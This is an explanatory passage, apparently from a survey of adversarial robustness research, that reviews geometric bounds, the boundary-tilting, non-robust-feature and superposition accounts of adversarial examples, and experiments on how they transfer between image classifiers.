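The flat-boundary formula explains why noise misses a nearby boundary, but not why the boundary is nearby in the first place. One answer is that in high dimension, almost every point has to be close to the edge of its class region, whatever the region's shape. The argument rests on isoperimetric inequalities, which limit how slowly a set can grow when we add a border of fixed width around it. On the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in D dimensions, it goes as follows:

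1. Choose a class whose region covers at most half of the sphere. Everything outside that region then covers at least half.
2. Add to this outside part every point within a distance ε of it. The points that remain are the safe ones, which no step of length ε can take out of the class region.
3. Of all sets that cover half the sphere, a half-sphere grows least when we add such a border. The safe part is therefore largest when the class boundary is a flat cut through the centre.
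4. Even then, hardly anything is safe. A random point's distance from a flat cut through the centre is typically about 1/√D, which is 0.018 for D = 3,072. A border of width 0.05 around a half-sphere covers at least 98.6% of the sphere.

In the third step, a smooth, flat boundary is the best case for the defender. An oscillating boundary leaves fewer safe points, but by this argument nearly every point is close to a misclassified one even without oscillation.

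Ford and colleagues used the Gaussian version of this inequality to test how compact the errors of trained networks are. If a network misclassifies a fraction μ of an image's noisy copies, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −sΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Only a single flat boundary reaches this maximum. The distances measured in five networks were close to this maximum.

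With s = 0.1 and 1% errors, the maximum is 0.23. If the errors formed parallel layers 0.001 thick, repeating every 0.1, they would also take up 1% of the space, but the median distance would be only about 0.025. An attack that moves in discrete steps could jump over layers this thin, so the measurement is strong evidence only against thicker ones.

### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested the isoperimetric argument on data whose geometry they knew exactly. Each class consists of random points on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

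Gilmer and colleagues then attacked the network by moving each point along its own sphere, so every altered point was still a possible data point with the same correct label. On the inner sphere, the nearest error the attack found was on average only 0.18 from the starting point, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When they repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

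They prove that if a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√D.

In 500 dimensions this allows a distance of 0.10 at an error rate of 1%, and 0.23 at an error rate of one in ten million. To double the distance allowed at 1%, a classifier would have to cut its error rate to about one in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues found that three kinds of network, trained on various amounts of data, came close to this limit whenever they made enough errors to measure the error rate. The largest network had eight layers and 29 million parameters. If the errors had been scattered over many small regions, the average point would have been much closer to an error than the maximum distance the limit allows. The errors must therefore have been nearly as compact as a single cap cut off by a flat boundary.

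The simplest of the three networks is the most useful counterexample to the oscillation hypothesis. Its hidden units square their inputs, so its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, a sphere stretched or compressed along perpendicular axes. A straight line can cross an ellipsoid at most twice, which rules out repeated oscillation. To separate the two classes perfectly, all 500 axes must have lengths between the two radii. After training on a million points, 325 axes had lengths outside this range, yet the network made no errors on 20 million random points. The deviations along different axes cancel out on a typical point, but an attacker can concentrate the change on the axes whose lengths are wrong.

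Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution. Further training lowered its average loss but distorted the ellipsoid, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. But the same network learned a perfect boundary from a random start when it had unlimited training data, so high dimension does not make errors unavoidable on this task.

### Bounds for any classifier

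The theorem about spheres requires the classifier to make some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, drop this condition and consider any data distribution on the cube. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches, where an even spread over the whole cube has a density of 1. If the classifier gives that class at most half of the cube, then a random member of the class is either misclassified or within an L2 distance ε of another label with probability at least

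1 − U × e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

This form comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrected an error in the original exponent. If each of ten classes filled its own tenth of the cube evenly, U would be 10, and at least 93% of images would be within a distance of 1 of another label. That distance is small compared with the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube, which is 55.4.

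The bound depends heavily on U. At ε = 1, it becomes uninformative once U exceeds about 145, which happens if a class occupies less than 1/145 of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that how vulnerable a classifier must be depends more on the data distribution than on the dimension.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) models images as the output of a generator, instead of assuming that they spread through the cube. The generator turns a list of k random Gaussian numbers into an image, and it is smooth: changing the list by a distance t moves the image by at most Lt. If no class makes up more than half of the images, over 80% of them are within 2L of an image with a different label. If we scale the images to a typical length of √k, this distance is small compared with that length whenever L is much less than √k.

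How small the step is depends on k. With L = 1 and k = 100, it is a fifth of the image's length, which people would easily notice. With k = 10,000, it is a fiftieth. The bound also applies to people, since it holds for any way of labelling the images. The three researchers point out that if small changes do not fool people, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both smooth and high-dimensional.

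### Photographs and the assumptions of the theorems

Photographs occupy too little of the cube for the bound of Shafahi and colleagues to be informative. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the volume that images occupy in three collections. For each class, they found the smallest box that held all of its images, with sides aligned to the main directions in which the images vary. They first added rotated, cropped and otherwise altered copies, because with fewer images than dimensions the box would have no volume. For 32 × 32 photographs of vegetable seeds, the average box had a volume of about e^(−0.80 × 3,072), or 10^(−1,067). For a class this concentrated, the bound gives no information until ε reaches about 28, which is more than the typical distance between two unrelated photographs.

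At higher resolutions the boxes were even smaller. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a proof that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in this way. The photographs meet that condition, but the classes must also be far enough apart.

Even so, attacks became easier as the resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the same pictures at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, using four network designs with and without various defences. They measured the mean squared change per brightness value at which attacks succeeded on 90% of the images that a network had classified correctly. For the most robust networks, this threshold fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 between the lowest and the highest resolution.

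Two simple cases help to interpret this. If someone enlarges a picture by copying each pixel into a block, all L2 distances grow in proportion to the picture's width, and the mean squared change that an attack needs can stay the same. If the L2 distance to the boundary stays fixed instead, the mean squared change must fall by a factor of 39, because there are 39 times as many values. Converting some of the results into L2 lengths gives:

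| | Fall in mean squared change | L2 length at 64 × 64 | L2 length at 400 × 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food photographs, most robust network | 5.6 times | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images, most robust network | 23 times | 0.93 | 1.22 |
| AI-generated images, undefended ResNet-50 | 132 times | 0.29 | 0.16 |

For the most robust networks, the results lie between the two simple cases. The L2 distance to the boundary grew as the resolution rose, but more slowly than the number of pixels. For the undefended ResNet-50, the boundary moved closer even in L2. That network had to tell which of ten image generators had made a picture, a task that probably depends on faint cues.

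These results establish a link between resolution and vulnerability, but not its cause. Larger pictures contain more fine detail, and three of the four designs were pretrained on ImageNet photographs, a form of pretraining that may suit some resolutions better than others. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

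They also extend the isoperimetric argument to attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. In the cube, even a region with a millionth of the volume lies within about 3.1 of more than 95% of all points. So every label can be fairly close to almost every point without alternating layers of labels. In their experiments, aiming for a particular label made attacks only slightly harder, and the difference shrank as the resolution rose. But the theorem applies only if each label covers a fixed share of the cube, which may not be true of networks. The networks that Borji and Lin tested gave almost all noise images the same few labels.

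### Tilted boundaries

If isoperimetry does not force the boundary close to photographs, something else must. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, attribute the closeness to boundary tilting. They argue that high dimension is not enough to produce adversarial examples, because some linear classifiers have none, however many pixels the images have. They also argue that high dimension is not required, since a boundary can tilt even in two dimensions, as the tilted rule's does.

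The data for the tilted rule lay exactly on a line, but a boundary can also tilt when the data lie only close to one. Suppose one class lies around s = 1 and the other around s = −1, t varies by only about 0.01 around 0 in both, and a classifier chooses the first class if the score s + 10t is positive. The boundary is then only about 0.1 from the centre of each class, but accuracy barely suffers because the 10t term typically changes the score by only 0.1.

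Training can produce such a tilt when it fits unusual examples. If one member of the first class lies at s = −0.05 and t = 0.01, the classifier gets it right only if the weight on t is greater than 5. Regularisation discourages this by penalising large weights. Tanay and Griffin found that strong regularisation brings a linear classifier close to the rule that picks the class with the nearest average image, and minimises adversarial examples. With very weak regularisation, the boundary tilts to fit the training data, and adversarial examples become strong.

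High dimension can make tilting easier, though. Instead of one weight of 10, a classifier could have a weight of 1 on each of 100 measurements that hardly vary. The boundary would be just as close, but no single weight would look unusual. Tilting is compatible with the flat-boundary formula, because the tilt explains why the boundary is close and the high dimension explains why noise doesn't reveal it.

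In MNIST, the distance from a digit to a boundary depends heavily on the boundary's direction. Gilmer and colleagues placed a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most, so that 1% of them fell on the far side. The digits were 6.59 from that side on average. With a boundary across a direction of low variance, only 0.01% of the digits were on the far side, but the average distance was 0.084. They also trained a convolutional network, which got 0.7% of digits wrong and whose nearest errors were 1.3 away on average. A model with the same error rate could have had its nearest errors about five times as far away. Isoperimetry therefore doesn't explain most of this network's vulnerability, but a partly tilted boundary could.

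*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the decision boundary's tilt along directions in which the data vary little. The shortest path to the boundary would then run more nearly along the data surface, so adversarial examples should lie closer to that surface than they do after ordinary training. In the paper's experiments they did lie closer, and training against stronger attacks brought them closer still.

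## What transfer between networks says about the cause

Many changes that make one network mislabel a photograph also push other networks into the same wrong class, which researchers call transfer. Training on photographs changed in this way can even teach a new network to recognise ordinary ones. Both results would be unlikely if the wrong labels near photographs were only accidents of a single training run. But an attacker can also construct adversarial examples that fool one network and almost no other, so accidents probably contribute too. Functions that do not oscillate can produce both kinds of error, so this evidence does not settle whether the label oscillates.

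### Any error and the same error

Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training digits into two halves and trained three small networks. A and B learned from the same half but had different layer sizes. C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the other half. For each test digit, they searched for the smallest change that fooled A, and then showed the altered digits to B and C. They also stretched every change to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel. The table shows how many digits each network got wrong:

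| | A | B (same images) | C (other images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smallest change that fools A, about 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise of 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Change stretched to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest changes only just cross A's boundary, so a network with a slightly different boundary may not be fooled by them. The stretched changes are a fairer test, and they fooled C 16 times as often as noise of the same size. For the other pairs of networks trained on different halves, the stretched changes fooled the second network between 22% and 50% of the time.

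These rates imply that the boundaries are far from independent. Suppose that C's boundary is flat and as far from a digit as A's. Moving the digit 1.6 times that distance directly towards A's boundary crosses C's only if the angle between the shortest routes to the two boundaries has a cosine above about 0.6. Two unrelated directions in 784 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036.

The stretched changes went about 1.1 farther in L2 length than the smallest changes, and all of them still fooled A. If labels alternated in narrow bands beyond the first boundary, some of the digits would have regained their correct label. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) describes a case that looks more like oscillation. As the change grew, the label went from wrong to correct, to wrong, to correct again, and then to wrong labels. A single ball-shaped region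 can't produce two returns to the correct label, but this is only one observation.

The figures from Szegedy and colleagues count any error, even when the networks choose different wrong labels. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* compared the labels that several ImageNet networks gave to images altered to fool one of them, VGG-16. When two networks both misclassified an image, they gave it the same wrong label 12% to 40% of the time. If they picked at random from the 999 wrong classes, they would agree about 0.1% of the time. That baseline is too low, because more than a hundred of the classes are kinds of dog and any two networks might confuse the same breeds, but such confusions are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

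A stricter test is whether a second network assigns the altered images to a wrong class chosen in advance. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, altered images to make a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 give such a class, then showed them to a newly trained ResNet-18. The new network gave the chosen label to 52.1% of them with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, and to 82.5% with an L2 limit of 2.5. A network that misclassified every image by picking at random among the nine wrong classes would have given the chosen label to 11%.

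Those two networks had the same design and training data, which favours transfer, and the L2 limit of 2.5 is five times the usual one. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) reports that attacks on ImageNet transfer far less often when they must produce a chosen class than when any error counts. A recent benchmark, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), allows attacks 300 steps when they aim for a chosen class and ten when any error counts. Two networks may therefore have the same nearest wrong class for an image but need different perturbations to reach an arbitrary class.

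An adversarial example that fools one network may not cause any error in another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that examples from a standard multi-step attack transferred weakly between ordinary classifiers but more strongly between adversarially trained ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that transfer is especially surprising if errors are scattered like the rational numbers, since each would then occur only at a very precise location. They suggested that networks all come to resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. Such a classifier learns nearly the same weights from different parts of the training set, so different networks would choose the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues did not think this explained every shared error.

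### Training on adversarial examples alone

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the shared errors come from patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average of

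min y × f(x + δ), the minimum running over every allowed change δ,

is also positive. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust.

For example, suppose that a certain stripe is 0.01 brighter than its surroundings in every photograph of one class and 0.01 darker in every photograph of the other. The stripe predicts the class perfectly, but a person can't see it in either version, and changing its brightness by 0.02 turns one version into the other. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a network for using the stripe.

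To test whether adversarial changes contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10.
2. They assigned each training image a target class. In one version of the experiment they drew the target at random. In the other they shifted every class by one, so that cats became deer and dogs became frogs.
3. They altered each image, by an L2 length of at most 0.5, to make the network give it the target label.
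4. They relabelled the altered image with its target class. To a person, the image looked unchanged and the new label simply looked wrong.
5. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The new network scored 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with shifted ones. Guessing would score 10%, and a network trained on the original data scored 95.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the new network scored 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with shifted ones.

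The result with shifted targets is the more remarkable. Every picture of a dog in that training set had the label "frog", yet the new network gave test photographs their true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the time. A network that learned from visible shapes would have labelled dogs as frogs and got almost every test photograph wrong.

If adversarial examples came from accidental oscillation, we would not expect this result. Suppose an altered dog image was labelled "frog" because it had landed in a band left over from the first network's training. The band's position would have nothing to do with real frogs. A new network could learn to detect whatever pushes images into such bands, but this would not help it recognise an unaltered frog. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) make essentially this argument in *Discussion and Author Responses* about any pattern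 that a network relies on but that does not predict the class of ordinary images.

Ilyas and colleagues also connected the result to transfer by training five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained in the ordinary way. The pattern also held for attacks aimed at a chosen class.

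In another experiment, they changed the training images instead of the labels. For each photograph, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same values in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these images was 85.4% accurate on normal test photographs and 21.85% accurate under L2 attacks of up to 0.5. The same attacks reduce the accuracy of a network trained on the original photographs to 0.0%. The training data must therefore be part of the cause, and the training procedure alone is unlikely to explain adversarial examples. The result does not exclude oscillation, because the rebuilt images also occupy different places in the input space.

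### Two objections to the relabelling experiment

Gabriel Goh pointed out that faint versions of robust features could leak into the altered images. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If an attack raises it by 0.1 whenever the random target is "cat", a network could learn to recognise cats from this slight but visible cue. They agree that this can happen with random targets, but with shifted targets the visible features consistently indicate the wrong label, and a small change cannot reverse them.

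Eric Wallace suggested instead that the new network may be copying the old one from its answers. A linear classifier with d inputs can be recovered from about d + 1 suitable answers, even if the inputs are meaningless. If a deep network could be copied this way, the copy would do well on ordinary photographs regardless of what had caused the errors.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that deep networks are far too flexible for so few outputs to determine them. They cite a failed attempt to reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its outputs on random images. That comparison is not entirely fair, because outputs on slightly altered photographs probably reveal more about a network than outputs on random images. Nakkiran's experiments offer a better test.

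### Errors that belong to one network

Nakkiran wanted adversarial examples that would fool only the network he was attacking. He trained ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting weights and searched for a change that minimised

(loss of the attacked network, measured against the chosen wrong label) + (average loss of the other ten, measured against the correct label).

The search therefore favours changes that cause one network to misclassify an image while the other ten still classify it correctly. With the 8/255 limit, it still made that network assign the chosen wrong label to 98.6% of the images, but only 0.8% of the examples had the same effect on a network not used in the search. With the L2 limit, the figures were 99.3% and 1.7%.

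Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted targets, using both ordinary attacks and his own. The table shows how often the new network gave ordinary test photographs their true label or the shifted one. The first and last rows are from Ilyas and colleagues. For the last row, they made the changes with an adversarially trained network, which mostly resists changes of that size.

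| How the training images were altered | True label | Shifted label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary attack, L2 up to 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ordinary attack, L2 up to 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Ordinary attack, L-infinity up to 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring attack, L2 up to 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Non-transferring attack, L-infinity up to 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Attack on an adversarially trained network, L2 up to 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |

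After training on the non-transferring examples, the new network classified dogs as frogs, matching the training labels. This weakens Wallace's objection, because nearly all of these labels were also the attacked network's predictions. If training on a network's predictions for altered photographs were enough to copy it, training on these examples should have copied it too. What the new network learns seems to depend on what the alterations contain.

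Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argues, has no non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little random noise in every pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 that had fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training labels misclassified almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. It had been robust after one pass through the data, before it fitted the wrong labels. His intuition is that fitting them requires a very steep function. This gives some support to the idea that fitting data can create errors near that data, though a steep function need not oscillate.

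Engstrom and colleagues accepted these findings. They replied that they had claimed only that many adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do, so correcting a network's accidental errors would not make it robust. They also noted that networks had learned nothing useful from the examples that failed to transfer, which fits the relationship between learning and transfer that Ilyas and colleagues had found across network designs. With the black and white squares, the network becomes vulnerable only when labels are wrong or it overfits.

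One of their replies is that networks trained on shifted labels learn the non-robust patterns better than the visible shapes. This is true of their own experiment, but in Nakkiran's version with the 8/255 limit, the visible shapes had more influence (40.4% against 23.7%). Even there, 23.7% is well above what a network relying only on visible shapes would score.

The two sides agree that both kinds of error exist, but not on how much each contributes to adversarial examples. Standard attacks mostly find changes that transfer, at least between similar networks. But Nakkiran could find a private error close to almost every image, so a network that ignored every non-robust feature might still be easy to fool.

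People on AI-safety forums often frame this as a dispute between Yudkowsky's "squiggles" and useful features. If adversarial examples are squiggles, the learned function has errors in regions the training data didn't cover. If they are useful features, the network has learned to use every pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. People usually cite transfer as evidence for features, since separately trained networks seem unlikely to make the same errors. Others reply that networks trained on the same task and similar data may share errors, just as programmers given the same puzzle often make the same mistake.

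### Interference between crowded features

A third account, superposition, explains how a shared mistake of this kind could arise. On this account, networks represent more features than they have units. Suppose a layer with 20 units represents 100 features, each as a direction in the layer's 20-dimensional space. At most 20 directions can be mutually perpendicular, so the features overlap, and activating one partly activates others. The overlap is usually harmless because only a few features are active in any one image.

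An attacker can activate many features at once. For 100 directions in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap, measured as a cosine, is at least about 0.2. If every overlap is 0.2 in size and the attacker changes each of the other 99 features by 0.05, choosing each sign to do the most harm, the reading for the target feature changes by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05 ≈ 1, as much as if that feature had appeared in the image with strength 1. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically shift the reading by only about 0.1.

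*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first linked superposition to adversarial examples in small artificial networks, whose vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Its claims about real networks were cautious. Gorton and Lewis go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples.

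Gorton and Lewis trained networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. A network packs in more features, and so has more superposition, when each feature appears less often in the data. By varying how often features appeared, they found that vulnerability to adversarial examples generally rose with superposition, apart from a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They also tested the reverse effect and found that adversarial training made the networks represent fewer features per unit. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

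In ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet, superposition could not be controlled or measured directly, so the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rebuild a layer's values from a small number of active features. At any given number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the layers of more robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. In the last of the four stages examined, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. Interference should produce such an increase, but an autoencoder might need more features to describe any unusual input.

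In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used the idea to explain transfer. In their artificial task, each input value counts as evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so they could check that an attack had not changed the correct label. Their networks had two linear layers with fewer units between them than classes. When they provided as many units as classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples.

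The share of attacks that transferred between networks depended on correlations in the data. When the inputs were independent, each network arranged its overlapping features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were active in pairs, 33% did. When neighbouring classes around a circle tended to be active together, the networks learned almost the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. The arrangements could still differ by a rotation, but a rotation preserves all the overlaps, so the best attack stays the same.

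These networks were entirely linear, so their labels could not oscillate. Yet their errors transferred between networks on one kind of data and not on another. An accidental arrangement of features can therefore prevent transfer, so a failure to transfer is not evidence of oscillation.

Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. In image classifiers with only two units before the ten CIFAR-10 class scores, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, the correlation fell to 0.16, and accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 58.7% to 89.3%. Interference between class directions therefore seems to explain little in a network with enough dimensions for them, unless strong regularisation makes it use fewer. Interference in earlier layers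 might matter more.

### Could two networks oscillate alike?

Transfer is compatible in principle with the oscillation hypothesis, because different networks could oscillate in the same places. Anyone who fits a polynomial of degree 10 to Runge's eleven points gets exactly the same swings. Similarly, two networks that fit the same mislabelled photographs could have errors around the same points.

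If shared data produced the oscillation, however, different data should move it. Runge's swings move when the marked points do, and a network trained on different photographs has different mislabelled ones. In the experiment with the divided digits, the stretched changes transferred 96% to 98% of the time between networks trained on the same half, and 22% to 50% of the time between networks trained on different halves. Chance features of the training sample may explain some of that difference, but they can't explain the errors that B and C shared, because those networks had different training images and different layer sizes.

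Network design also affects transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found strong transfer between similar networks, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, but less between unrelated designs. In *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020), adversarial examples for a standard network transferred poorly to a different kind of classifier trained on the same images. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that a shared base network mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and data mattered more for another. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) constructs a task on which adversarial examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models. So a shared design could cause some shared errors, and it might in theory produce shared oscillation.

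The measurements suggest that shared oscillation does not cause transfer. If it did, we would expect networks with more fragments or linear pieces to agree more. But the narrow networks that Somepalli and colleagues found most fragmented disagreed about where the fragments were, even though they had the same design and training images. Adversarially trained networks share more of their errors than ordinary ones do, although Sotoudeh and Thakur found that they have fewer linear pieces.

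The oscillation explanation also has difficulty accounting for the relabelling experiment. If two networks had identical bands, adversarial examples made for one would work equally well on the other. But training a third network on those examples would help it recognize real frogs only if the bands followed patterns found in real frogs, and then the data would be determining the labels in those regions.

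Nakkiran's adversarial examples that fool only one network fit the hypothesis better. They lie within 8/255 of almost every image and differ from network to network, as we would expect if they were accidents of training. But he reported only the labels of the final examples, not how the label changed between the original image and the example or beyond it. His results therefore do not distinguish a series of bands with alternating labels from a single boundary that only one network has.
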